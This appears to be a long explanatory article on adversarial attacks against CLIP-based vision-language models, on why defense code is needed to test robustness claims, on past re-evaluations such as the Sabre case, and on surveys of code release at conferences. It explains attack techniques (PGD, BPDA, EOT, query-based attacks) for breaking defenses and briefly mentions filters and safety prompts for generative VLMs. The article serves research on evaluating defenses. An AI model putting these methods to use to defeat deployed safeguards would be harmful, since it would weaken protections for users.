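# Releasing code for vision-language model defenses and reproducing their robustness results

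## What a robustness claim for a vision-language model says

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that processes images and text together. Some VLMs match an image to the text that describes it best, and others write answers to questions about an image. An attacker can make a VLM, like nearly any neural network, misidentify what a photograph shows by changing its pixels by amounts too small to see. Researchers have proposed many defenses, and a paper on a new defense usually leads with a figure for how often the defended model stays correct under attack. Whether anyone else can check that figure depends heavily on the artifact, which is whatever the authors release with the paper, such as code, trained weights, data, attack scripts, or logs.

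### CLIP and the models built on it

Most of this work uses CLIP, a model from OpenAI. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained its two networks together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, as described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. The image encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, called its feature, and the text encoder does the same for text. Training made the features of matching pairs more similar and those of mismatched pairs less similar.

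The trained model can then sort images into classes without any further training for the task, which researchers call zero-shot classification. The user writes a prompt for each class, such as "A photo of a dog.", and the text encoder computes a feature for each prompt. CLIP picks the class whose prompt has the highest cosine similarity to the image, that is, the smallest angle between the two features. A standard formula converts the similarities into probabilities:

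$$p(k \mid x)=\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(f(x),g_k)/\gamma)}{\sum_j \exp(\mathrm{sim}(f(x),g_j)/\gamma)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the feature of image $x$, $g_k$ is the feature of the prompt for class $k$, and the constant $\gamma$ controls how strongly the probabilities favor the nearest prompt.

Generative VLMs, which answer in text, often use CLIP's image encoder. A small trained adapter converts the image features into a form that a large language model can process alongside the user's question. A change to the image that corrupts CLIP's features can therefore affect every system that uses the same encoder, as Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReACT-CLIP*.

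### Adversarial examples and the attacks that find them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that the model gets it wrong. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value. These values run from 0 to 255 in an ordinary image file, so a budget of 1/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each one by at most 1. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) reports that, across 16 datasets, undefended CLIP had an average accuracy of 61.51% on unaltered images (the clean accuracy) and 2.70% on images attacked at this budget.

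They used projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write its update as

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y)\right)\right)$$

The loss $L$ rises as the model's probability for the correct class $y$ falls. Its gradient shows which direction to change each pixel in to raise the loss. The attack takes a step of size α in that direction, and the projection Π then brings any pixel value that exceeds the budget back within it. PGD-10 does this ten times.

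PGD depends on settings the user has to choose, and a poor choice makes a model look more robust than it is. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, each with a different loss. FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction, and Square Attack uses only the model's outputs, not its gradients. Croce and Hein proposed the set as a minimal test for any new defense, not as the strongest possible attack.

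Attacks also differ in the access they assume. A white-box attacker has complete knowledge of the model and its parameters, while a black-box attacker lacks that knowledge but may be able to send the model inputs and see its outputs. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) argues that in a compelling test, the attacker should at least know the architecture and training algorithm and be able to query the model.

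### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is an average of worst cases. For each test image, consider every altered version within the budget. The image scores 1 if the model classifies all of them correctly and 0 if it gets even one wrong. For $N$ images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$ and a classifier $h$:

$$\mathrm{RA}(\epsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathbf{1}\left[h(x_i+\delta)=y_i\right]$$

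*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) explains that researchers usually can't compute robust accuracy exactly because there are too many possible alterations to each image. Instead, they run an attack and report the share of images on which it found no adversarial example. The published number is therefore an upper bound on the true value, which may be much lower, and a better attack can reduce it.

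A larger budget allows every alteration that a smaller one does, so true robust accuracy can never rise as the budget grows, which is easy to check in a results table. Malik and colleagues report 58.47% for their defense at 1/255 and 61.04% at 4/255. They sensibly explain that the defense has more trouble telling weak attacks from clean images and leaves some of the attacked images uncorrected. But an attacker with a budget of 4/255 can also use the weaker attack, so by the paper's own results, robust accuracy at 4/255 is at most 58.47%.

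### Three kinds of defense

Adversarial fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The trainer attacks a batch of training images, updates the encoder to handle the altered images better, and repeats. Mądry and colleagues describe this as a nested problem of finding the weights that minimize the loss after an attacker has maximized it. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) surveys the versions for CLIP. TeCoA trains the image encoder to match attacked images to the text of the correct class. FARE uses no labels and keeps the features of attacked images close to the original CLIP's features for the clean versions. Clean accuracy tends to fall. In Xing and colleagues' tests, TeCoA raised average robust accuracy at 1/255 from 2.70% to 26.54% but lowered clean accuracy from 61.51% to 40.25%.

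A test-time defense alters the input, the features or the prompt when an image arrives, without changing the trained weights. TTC, the method of Xing and colleagues, adds random noise to the image and measures how far its feature moves. They had found that the features of attacked images move unusually little under weak noise. If the movement falls below a threshold, TTC runs a few PGD steps to push the image away from its original feature; otherwise it only adds the noise. Over the 16 datasets, TTC had 59.75% clean accuracy and 39.17% robust accuracy against an attacker who knew the weights but not the defense. ReACT-CLIP, the defense of Malik and colleagues, corrects the feature instead of the image. It averages the features of ten noisy copies and moves the original feature toward and past that average. The amount of noise varies from image to image, and a separate score determines whether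 to correct at all.

Filters and safety prompts protect generative VLMs, for which the concern is often a harmful answer rather than a wrong label. A filter is a separate model or rule that screens the image and question before they reach the VLM, or the answer before it reaches the user. A safety prompt, which the operator places before each user question, instructs the VLM to refuse harmful requests. Free-text answers can't be scored against a fixed list of correct classes, so another model or rule, called the judge, decides whether each answer is harmful.

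### Taking one claim apart

At the smallest perturbation budget, 1/255, Malik and colleagues' main result is 58.47% robust accuracy under PGD-10, averaged over 12 datasets. Anyone testing this result needs to know much more than these details.

- The model and its weights. Malik and colleagues use the CLIP variant ViT-B/32. The name "CLIP" alone would not settle this, since Radford and colleagues trained eight main variants and mostly report results for a ninth, a version of the largest Vision Transformer with extra training on bigger images.

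- Image resolution and preprocessing. Fu and Zhang give 224 by 224 pixels for their own comparison of defenses on ViT-B/32. Xing and colleagues found that preprocessing significantly affected the accuracy of fine-tuned models on CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and STL10, three datasets of small images.

- The class prompts. On the ImageNet dataset, Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 points of accuracy by replacing the bare class name with "A photo of a {label}." and another 3.5 by combining 80 different prompts. The prompts affect the attack as well, because its loss comes from the class probabilities.

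- The test images and the averaging. The 12 datasets hold 142,606 test images, but each dataset counts equally in the average. One image from the texture dataset DTD, which has 1,880, therefore weighs about 16 times as much as one from Caltech256, which has 30,607. Caltech256 is also the dataset on which Malik and colleagues calibrated the defense.

- The settings of the defense. Lowering ReACT-CLIP's threshold for correcting an image from 0.9 to 0.6 raises robust accuracy at 1/255 from 55.27% to 59.62% and costs 1.6 points of clean accuracy. The headline figure belongs to a threshold of 0.7.

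- The attack's steps and loss. "PGD-10" fixes the number of steps and leaves open the step size, the loss and the starting point. When Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum at one step size on a large set of defended models, average robust accuracy was 54.84% with the usual cross-entropy loss and 50.42% with a loss that compares the correct class with its closest rival.

- What the attacker knows. Malik and colleagues craft the altered images against plain CLIP, before the defense acts, so their figure does not cover an attacker who targets the whole system.

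- Which images count. They attack only the images that undefended CLIP classified correctly and pass the rest through the defense unaltered.

Such details can change a result substantially. Malik and colleagues also tested TTC and report 32.35% accuracy under PGD-10 at 1/255, while Xing and colleagues' own results average 40.6% over the same 12 datasets. The two papers report nearly identical accuracy for plain CLIP, 66.5% on clean images and 3.4% under attack, which suggests that both teams used the same model, prompts and test images (Xing and colleagues do not name the CLIP variant). The gap more likely comes from how each team ran the defense or which images it attacked. The choice of images to attack cannot fully explain the gap, because TTC's clean accuracy also differs, at 65.5% in Xing and colleagues' results and 62.6% in Malik and colleagues'.

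### Reproduction, replication and re-evaluation

A reproduction tests only whether another team can obtain the published result with the authors' released code and weights. A replication tests whether the result holds when the other team writes its own implementation, which would probably not contain a bug from the authors' scripts. A re-evaluation tests the same defense with a new or stronger attack, or with corrected scoring, to check whether it is as robust as claimed.

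The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that awards badges to papers whose artifacts pass review, swapped its definitions of "replicability" and "reproducibility" in 2020. Before then, it used "replicability" for work with the authors' artifact and "reproducibility" for work with an independent one, so older papers may use the terms in those senses.

A successful reproduction is not evidence that the original attack was strong enough. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but two cases. For 13 models, the drop exceeded 10 points. Rerunning the original evaluation scripts on those models could still have produced the higher figures.

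Matching numbers in two tables also do not always mean that someone reran the experiment. Fu and Zhang's survey lists clean and robust accuracy for TTC on nine datasets, and all 18 numbers match Xing and colleagues' to two decimal places. TTC draws fresh random noise on every run, and Xing and colleagues report standard deviations of up to 0.38 points between runs on those datasets. A new run would almost certainly have produced different decimals, so the survey's figures were evidently copied from the original paper.

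## Why a defense's code is needed to test its claim

Rerunning TTC could have confirmed the published figures, but only against the attack used to produce them. Building a stronger attack usually requires having the exact defense.

### A measured value is only an upper bound

Suppose a tester has a set of attacks $\mathcal{A}$, and each attack $A$ turns a test image $x_i$ into an altered image $A(x_i)$ within the budget. Then

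$$\mathrm{RA}(\epsilon)\ \le\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{A\in\mathcal{A}}\mathbf{1}\left[h(A(x_i))=y_i\right]\ \le\ \min_{A\in\mathcal{A}}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[h(A(x_i))=y_i\right]$$

The expression on the right is the lowest accuracy under any single attack. The middle one counts an image as correct only if the model got it right under every attack in the set. If one attack fools the model on half of the images and another fools it on the other half, accuracy is 50% under each attack alone, but the middle expression is 0%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends reporting the middle one. True robust accuracy can be lower than both, because it covers every possible alteration.

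Adding an attack to the evaluation can lower a defense's measured robustness but never raise it. Even if a defense withstands every attack tried, one new successful attack is enough to refute its claim of robustness. A few defenses have a mathematically proven lower bound, but for the rest, the reliability of the published figure depends on the strength of the attack used to measure it.

### Why a stronger attack needs the exact defense

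If a defense compresses, rounds or denoises the image first, the gradient that PGD follows must pass through that step, and some steps have no usable gradient. Rounding, for example, has a gradient of zero almost everywhere.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* introduced a way around this called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real defense to get the output, but when it computes the gradient, it replaces the awkward step with a similar smooth function. If a preprocessing step $g$ returns nearly the same image, the simplest replacement is to pretend that $g$ does nothing:

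$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}}\ \approx\ \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

Attacking a randomized defense requires a different method, because the gradient from one run may not work on the next. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) averages the gradients from many runs, so that the altered image works against most of the defense's random choices.

Both methods run the defense at every step of the attack. A tester who works from the paper alone may guess a threshold wrongly or leave out a rounding step. The attack then targets a different system, so its result may not apply to the published defense.

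Code can also show why an attack fails. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined a defense that combines the votes of many small classifiers in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). The idea was easy to understand from the defense's paper, but in the code they found several exponentials and logarithms in a row, which made the gradients numerically unstable. They removed some of these operations, changed the attack's loss and attacked each image several times. Accuracy fell from the reported 57% to under 5%.

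### Gradient masking and its warning signs

That defense is an example of gradient masking, which spoils the gradients that attacks follow but does not eliminate adversarial examples. The usual causes are steps with missing or wrong gradients, randomness, and computations so long that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control.

Masking is often accidental, but one defense that Tramèr and colleagues tested was designed to mask gradients. Its network sets all but the largest values in each layer to zero, so its output jumps after tiny changes to the image. Tramèr and colleagues estimated a smoother gradient from 20,000 small random changes to each image, and accuracy fell from 50% to 0.16%.

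*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* gives five warning signs that a tester can look for in the results:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one. An iterative attack should be at least as strong, since it can correct its direction as it goes. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, saw this sign in the original results for one of the defenses they tested.

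- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one, even though a white-box attacker can use any black-box method. Thermometer encoding, a defense that turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, had 80% accuracy against its designers' white-box attack and 67% against images crafted on another model.

- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images. Without a limit, the attacker could replace the whole picture with one from another class.

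- Random changes produce adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.

- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

ReACT-CLIP's robust accuracy is higher at 4/255 than at 1/255, which is an example of the last sign. Masked gradients can't be the cause, because the attack was on plain CLIP and never used the defense's gradients. A tester can use the signs to recognize a weak attack, but still has to find out what weakened it.

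In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues turned problems like these into six automatic checks. One flags gradients that are zero or impossible to compute, and another flags attacks that were still making progress when they stopped. A third flags attacks that find an adversarial example but discard it. They found this fault in the PGD code of the four most-used Python libraries for such attacks, which returned the last image even if an earlier one had fooled the model. They caution that a defense can pass all six checks and still fail against a stronger attack.

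### The re-evaluations of 2017 to 2022

Four studies show how often published robustness figures have failed under stronger attacks. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, co-wrote the first three. Nearly all the defenses in these studies protected image classifiers, and none protected a VLM.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. The methods came from the first seven papers on the subject, which left little room for picking easy targets. Six of the ten did much worse than their designers believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about the detector. Carlini and Wagner then designed an attack for each method and broke all ten. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

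One of the ten methods trains the classifier to put adversarial examples in an extra class. It caught 98.5% of the images that Carlini and Wagner had crafted against the undefended model. When they attacked the defended model directly, they succeeded every time, with changes to the images that were only about 10% larger on average.

Carlini and Wagner wrote their own versions of at least three of the methods. They also trained another detector themselves, which was very difficult. Their best version of it reproduced the 99% detection rate on simple attacks, which suggests that their copy was sound. Against a stronger attack, it caught 81% of the altered images and wrongly rejected 28% of the clean ones. Testing whether the designers' detector would have done better would have required the original weights.

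The next study, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, covered all nine defenses that were accepted at the 2018 machine-learning conference ICLR and claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial examples. The researchers could not lower the accuracy claimed for either, so a strong attack does not defeat every defense.

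Complete code was public for only four of the nine defenses, and the researchers wrote and released their own versions of all nine. Their test of thermometer encoding shows that a defense can be weak even when its published result is reproduced. Using its designers' attack on a model that combined the encoding with adversarial training, they obtained the published 80% accuracy. When they attacked the same model with BPDA, accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding did better, at about 50%.

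By 2020, most designers were trying to break their own defenses. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, found that only three of thirteen papers lacked an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defense. Tramèr and colleagues still broke all thirteen defenses. They chose the papers from three leading machine-learning conferences to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not a failure rate for the field.

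Some mistakes in the original tests were mundane. One defense had been tested against attacks that ran for only ten small steps. Tripling the step size cut the defense's accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 steps cut it to 10%. Attacking each image three times lowered it to 7%, and a newer attack succeeded on the remaining images.

Tramèr and colleagues had the designers' code for all thirteen defenses, either from a public release or on request, and read it to work out where each one might fail. Before publishing, they offered to share code or adversarial examples with the designers of every defense so that the designers could check the attacks themselves. The designers of twelve defenses confirmed that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not respond. These confirmations are strong evidence because the designers knew their systems best, had every reason to object, and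 would probably have noticed if the testers had set a defense up incorrectly.

The 2022 study is the most relevant to CLIP because Croce and colleagues tested nine defenses that, like TTC, run an optimization on each input when it arrives. All nine had lower robust accuracy than reported, by under 5 points for one defense and over 50 for another. Four made an already robust model slightly less robust, and all nine made it slower, one by a factor of more than 500.

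One defense had no released code, so Croce and colleagues built it from the description in its paper. For another, they had code but no trained model, and some of the settings were undocumented. They searched for settings that worked and measured 34.5% accuracy under the original type of attack, compared with about 50% in the defense's paper. Their adaptive attack then cut this to 5.6%. This is a convincing break of their copy, but we can't tell from it why the copy started some 15 points below the original, or exactly how far the original's accuracy would have fallen.

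In October 2025, researchers reported that most of the language-model defenses they tested also failed against attacks designed to defeat them. A re-evaluation of CLIP defenses followed in 2026.

### The Sabre case

Sabre, a defense by Diallo and Patras, appeared at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top computer security conference. Sabre filters each image before passing it to an adversarially trained classifier. Diallo and Patras reported that attacks at a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 29% for the best earlier defense.

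In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) traced this result to an error in the evaluation code. The code used BPDA, so the attack computed gradients as if the filter did nothing. The filter already had a usable gradient, so BPDA only weakened the attack. Carlini removed BPDA by changing one line, and accuracy on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, fell below 5% at a budget of 0.3 (with pixels scaled from 0 to 1). It reached 0% when he raised the number of attack steps from 7 to 100. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 also fell to 0%.

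Diallo and Patras acknowledged the break and released a second version that rounded the pixel values first. Their paper had not mentioned rounding. They told Carlini that it had always been part of the defense and was not important enough to describe. They had written a rounding function that was meant to have a gradient, but a mistake in it made the gradient lead attacks away from adversarial examples almost everywhere.

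This time, Carlini added BPDA around the rounding step, again by changing one line. His attack then succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image. On MNIST, where the new version of Sabre turned every pixel fully black or white, the attack succeeded on 21% of images. In 2017, other researchers had reported a 13% attack success rate against a defense that only turned pixels black or white, so the rest of Sabre seemed to add no protection.

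Carlini trained the CIFAR-10 model himself because Diallo and Patras did not supply one. They replied that the fix was incomplete and that the defense needed a different adjustment for CIFAR-10. Carlini (2024) recounts in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* that he emailed them six times in six weeks for the details, then asked the conference's program chairs for help. He received nothing he could test and published his findings on May 6, 2024.

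The third version came out later that month, with about 300 lines of changes and a trained CIFAR-10 model. It rounded the inputs to eight levels, this time without trying to provide a gradient. PGD therefore made no progress, and the defense appeared to have 90% robust accuracy. Accuracy fell to 0% when Carlini turned off the rounding during the attack and turned it back on to score the results.

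On June 4, Diallo and Patras released a fourth version without rounding. They said it matched the original experiments, although they had earlier called rounding necessary and said they had accidentally left it out of the first release. Carlini ran this version unmodified on CIFAR-10 and got 100% accuracy under PGD, while the paper reported 93%. The attack was making the images easier to classify, so he added a minus sign to reverse its direction, and accuracy fell to 4%. He sent the altered images to Diallo and Patras, but they would not verify them.

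Nearly everything known about this exchange comes from Carlini, but anyone with the code can check his one-line changes. He also printed Diallo and Patras's response to his criticisms of their evaluation. They had taken "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks for each image, and had left attacks designed against Sabre to future work.

The original error was in the evaluation itself, so rerunning the first version of the released code would probably have reproduced the high accuracy without exposing the error, although Carlini reports no unmodified run of that version. The third version looked 90% robust when run as released. A rerun raised doubts only about the fourth version, because its result didn't match the paper.

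But having the code also allowed Carlini to find the errors. The paper described Sabre as fully differentiable, so readers had no reason to expect that the attack would ignore the filter's gradient. A tester could have rebuilt the filter from the paper and perhaps broken that copy, but Diallo and Patras could then have replied that the copy was not their defense, much as they did when Carlini attacked a model he had trained himself.

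### What a tester can find without the code

Some of Sabre's problems were visible in the paper. On MNIST, Diallo and Patras reported over 60% accuracy at a budget of 0.5. Carlini explains that this is impossible. On a scale from 0 to 1, no pixel is more than 0.5 from medium gray, so an attacker with this budget can turn every image into the same gray square. The model has to give all these squares the same label, and with ten digits, it will be right only about 10% of the time.

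Sabre was also more accurate under attack than without one. On a dataset of spoken commands, its accuracy was 83.57% on unaltered recordings and 95.68% under a 20-step PGD attack. Diallo and Patras explained that the filter removes noise from clean and attacked inputs alike. But, as Carlini points out, an attacker would then do better to leave the recordings unaltered than to use the attacks in the paper. Both faults were easy enough to spot that GPT-4 found them when Carlini gave it screenshots from the paper and a published checklist for robustness tests, and he checked its answers himself.

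Impossible figures prove that an evaluation is flawed, but they don't give the correct value. A defense with a faulty test could still be fairly robust at smaller budgets. Carlini needed the code to show that Sabre's accuracy was 0%.

Some attacks also work without the code. Croce and colleagues tested a defense that adjusts each image to make the classifier more confident in its first answer. They used RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label, and allowed it 10,000 queries. The model had 66.6% robust accuracy with or without the defense, while the defense's designers had reported 79.2%. Raising confidence in the same answer does not change the label, so the defense had no effect on this attack. RayS can be run without knowing how a defense works, but it requires a running copy to query.

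An attacker can also train a similar model and attack that one instead. Carlini and Wagner tried this on the detector with the extra class, training their copy on separate data, and 98% of the altered images also fooled the original. They had to know how the defense worked and how its designers had trained it, but they didn't need the trained model.

A tester who attacks a defense without its code learns much less from a failed attack than from a successful one, because there is no good way to tell whether the defense is robust or the attack suits it badly. Standard attacks have the same problem even when the tester can run the complete defense. AutoAttack's developers had tested it on four of the thirteen defenses in the 2020 study by Tramèr and colleagues, who completely broke two that AutoAttack had only partly broken. They concluded that no automatic tool can replace an attack designed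 by hand for the particular defense.

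## How much defense code is released, and what conferences require

Carlini could test Sabre because its designers released code, although the first release lacked a trained CIFAR-10 model. Many papers come with no code, and a link in a paper may lead to an empty page, a partial release, or everything needed to test the defense.

### Levels of release

Authors usually publish code in a repository, an online folder that records every change. Most repositories are on the website GitHub. The contents of the repository determine what a tester can do.

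| What the authors release | What another team can do |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Ask the authors, or rebuild the defense from the paper |
| A repository without code, often with a promise to add it | The same |
| Code for the defense | Run the defense, after training any weights it needs |
| Code and trained weights | Attack the exact model from the paper |
| Code, weights, attack scripts and outputs | Rerun the original attack, look for errors in it, and recount the score |

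Missing weights are a bigger problem for adversarial fine-tuning than for TTC. A tester without the fine-tuned weights has to retrain the model and ends up testing a slightly different one. TTC uses CLIP's weights, which OpenAI has published, so a tester needs only the code and the settings.

Releasing the attack scripts behind a robustness claim matters as much as releasing the defense, since the original error in Sabre was in the evaluation code. The most useful outputs to release are the altered images and the model's prediction for each one. With the predictions and the correct labels, anyone can recompute the score on an ordinary laptop. The surveys described below did not count attack scripts or saved outputs separately, so they can't show how often a tester could rerun a robustness test in full.

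### Finding out what a repository holds

Links to code are easy to miss. Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, often found them in footnotes and sometimes in the reference list. They also searched for each paper's title and checked the authors' websites, and they found one repository only through a Twitter thread. Papers with Code, a website that matched papers to repositories, could help with this search until it shut down in July 2025.

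The share of papers found to have released code depends considerably on how thoroughly someone searches. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, searched the full text of papers accepted at three large conferences in 2024 and found code for 49% of them. They note that an earlier count for the same conferences, which used only the abstracts, found 20%.

The next step is to check the files in the repository. Hicsonmez and colleagues asked whether each repository had training code, test code, instructions for each, and weights for the paper's own method, and whether users had reported problems. They required a quotation or a file path as evidence for each answer, and otherwise recorded "unknown". Someone checking a defense by hand could follow the same rule and also look for attack scripts, the settings behind each published result, and saved outputs. Reading the instructions isn't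 enough, because Olszewski and colleagues found many repositories whose code loaded trained models that were missing.

The tester should also record the date and the commit ID of the code tested. Sabre's code went through four versions that behaved differently, so "the released code" could mean any of them.

### Code at machine-learning and vision conferences

Hicsonmez and colleagues conducted the largest of the surveys. They downloaded 55,377 papers from 2021 to 2025 from two leading computer vision conferences (CVPR and ICCV) and three leading general machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). They used a language model to pick the link in each paper most likely to lead to the authors' code. A program then tried to download the repository, and they used the language model to assess its contents.

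Of the 18,029 papers accepted at the five conferences in 2025, 47% had training or test code, 39% had training code, and 20% had trained weights. The table gives percentages of accepted papers, calculated from the survey's counts. ICCV takes place every two years.

| Conference | Training code, 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Training or test code, 2025 | Weights, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
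| CVPR | 37 | 45 | 43 | 43 | 39 | 44 | 26 |
| ICCV | 40 | – | 46 | – | 35 | 41 | 25 |
| ICLR | 47 | 51 | 50 | 49 | 45 | 51 | 22 |
| ICML | 30 | 39 | 40 | 40 | 39 | 44 | 16 |
| NeurIPS | 37 | 37 | 43 | 47 | 36 | 49 | 17 |

Authors became less likely to release training code in 2025, according to counts by Hicsonmez and colleagues. The share fell at all five conferences, though by less than one point at ICML. Hicsonmez and colleagues conclude more broadly that code sharing declined markedly at all five, but their figures for training and test code taken together don't support this. By that measure, ICML's share rose slightly, from 43.7% to 44.5%, and ICLR's fell by less than a point.

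The steep drop at NeurIPS may be partly a measurement error. In 2025, the language model extracted a supposed code link from 96% of NeurIPS papers, but the program failed to download 41% of those links, compared with 29% at ICML and 21% at CVPR. Each NeurIPS paper ends with a standard checklist that links to the conference's own code policy. The model could have extracted that link instead of the one to the authors' repository, and so missed some released code.

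Hicsonmez and colleagues adjusted their instructions to the model until its answers matched a person's on 100 papers. They believe the remaining errors are small and slightly overstate how much code exists, but they lacked the resources to calculate error margins.

About one in five of the repositories the program downloaded for the 2025 papers had neither training nor test code. Some were probably datasets or tools that the model had misidentified as the paper's code, but others held only a short description. Hicsonmez and colleagues say it is easy to find repositories that have been marked "code coming soon" for a year or more.

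They also counted open complaints about installation or reproducibility. These rose from 25 for CVPR 2024 papers to 177 for CVPR 2025 papers, and from 22 for ICCV 2023 papers to 182 for ICCV 2025 papers. At NeurIPS they fell from 67 to 43. These counts are hard to interpret because older repositories have had more time to attract complaints, but their owners have also had more time to close them. A repository without complaints may work well, or it may be that nobody has tried to run it.

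Authors who withhold code tend to say that they had no time to tidy it, that the person who wrote it has left, or that their company objects. Hicsonmez and colleagues don't consider either of the first two a good reason and find the third debatable. They found that papers with code have more than twice as many citations on average as papers without it, but note that this is only a correlation. Better-known teams may be more likely to release code.

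### Machine-learning papers at security conferences

The survey of the five conferences did not test whether the code worked, but Olszewski and colleagues did so for a narrower field. They collected 744 papers that used machine learning, published from 2013 to 2022 at the four top security conferences: ACM CCS, IEEE S&P, NDSS and USENIX Security. The papers cover topics such as malware detection and password guessing, and only some are about adversarial examples.

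They found code for 298 of the 744 papers, or 40%. About 1% promised code for later or linked to an empty repository, and some of these still had no code years after publication. Only 17% of the repositories included a trained model. Readers often could not make up for missing code by using the paper, since 267 papers did not describe the model's settings at all and another 165 described them only in part.

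Olszewski and colleagues then tried to run all 298 repositories. They spent up to an hour on setup and repairs for each, and if they had to train a model, they stopped after ten hours. They counted a result as reproduced if it came within 5% of the published one.

Of the 298 repositories, 166 (56%) did not run and 59 (20%) gave the claimed results. The rest gave different results or lacked parameters, files or usable output. The paper gives the share that ran as 44% in one place and 42% in another, and for each conference its counts add up to one more than the number of repositories. These errors are too small to affect the conclusion. Of all 744 papers, about 8% had code that another team could find, run and use to reproduce the published result.

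The team would probably have got more of the code to work with more time, so these figures describe what a tester can expect from a brief attempt. They also don't show that the 59 successful papers were right, because, as Olszewski and colleagues note, an error in the code carries over into a reproduction.

A more recent count covers all security topics. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Rani and Rossow (2026) set out to scan released artifacts for security flaws, starting from a catalogue of 2,268 papers published at the same four conferences from 2023 to 2025. The catalogue had no usable link for 352 papers, and 24 downloads failed, which left 1,892 artifacts. Of these, 1,388 contained source code and 504 had only other material, such as datasets, documents or model weights.

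That is 61% of the catalogue, compared with 40% in the earlier survey. The two figures should not be read as a trend, because one covers machine-learning papers and the other covers the whole field, and the catalogue may not list every accepted paper. Rani and Rossow did not try to reproduce any results. The 504 artifacts without code show that a paper can truthfully state that its artifact is available even when there is no code to run.

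### From 1,652 candidate papers to 46 that ran

The best count of released defense code is a by-product of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests whether language models can independently break defenses against adversarial examples. Building it required a large collection of working defenses for image classifiers.

The researchers began with nearly all of the 612,495 papers uploaded to the preprint server arXiv over ten years. A simple text classifier reduced these to just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial machine learning, and GPT-4o reduced those to 1,652 that might propose a defense. The researchers removed papers without a link to a code-hosting site and checked the rest by hand. They kept 211 papers that definitely proposed a defense, had code, and differed enough from one another. They were able to run the code for 46 of these.

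The 78% share of papers with broken code may not hold for defense papers in general, because Carlini and colleagues chose their 211 papers for variety. Dozens of variants of adversarial training differ only in how the model is trained, and an attack on one would probably work on the others, so the researchers included only one or a few. If the code for these variants is easier or harder to run than average, a random sample of defenses would have given a different share.

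The result also depends on the team's time limit of a few hours for each defense. Some of the code was many years old and relied on outdated software. On the other hand, the collection includes versions written by third parties, so some of the 46 papers may be included only because someone other than the original authors wrote the code.

The count also does not show that the other 165 papers are wrong. Carlini and colleagues say they make no such claim, and that in many cases they could not set up the right software. A defense that does not run has not been attacked, so its robustness is as uncertain as before.

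The drop from 1,652 to 211 is not a release rate either. The GPT-4o screening was deliberately permissive and let through many papers that were not about defenses, and the researchers later removed some defenses with code because they were too similar to others.

The count does show that a tester should expect to spend more than a few hours on each defense. A few hours were usually not enough even for this expert team, which had a strong interest in getting the code to run.

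### Code for CLIP defenses

None of these surveys has a separate figure for defenses of CLIP. Some evidence comes from papers that compare a new defense with older ones, since this often requires running the older code. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* introduces MAC, a test-time defense that makes several altered copies of each image, pushes them away from their original features, and averages the results. The paper compares MAC with TTC and with R-TPT and TAPT, two defenses that adjust the prompts when an image arrives. It uses the official code with default settings for all three.

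| Defense | Public repository | What the MAC comparison shows about the code |
|---|---|---|
| TTC | Yes | It ran on four CLIP variants, from ResNet-50 to ViT-L/14 |
| R-TPT | Yes, named in the abstract of *R-TPT* (2025) | It ran on ViT-L/14, among others |
| TAPT | Yes | It comes with the precomputed values it needs for ViT-B/16 only |
| TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE | Not needed for the comparison | Nothing, because MAC's designers copied the results from Xing and colleagues |

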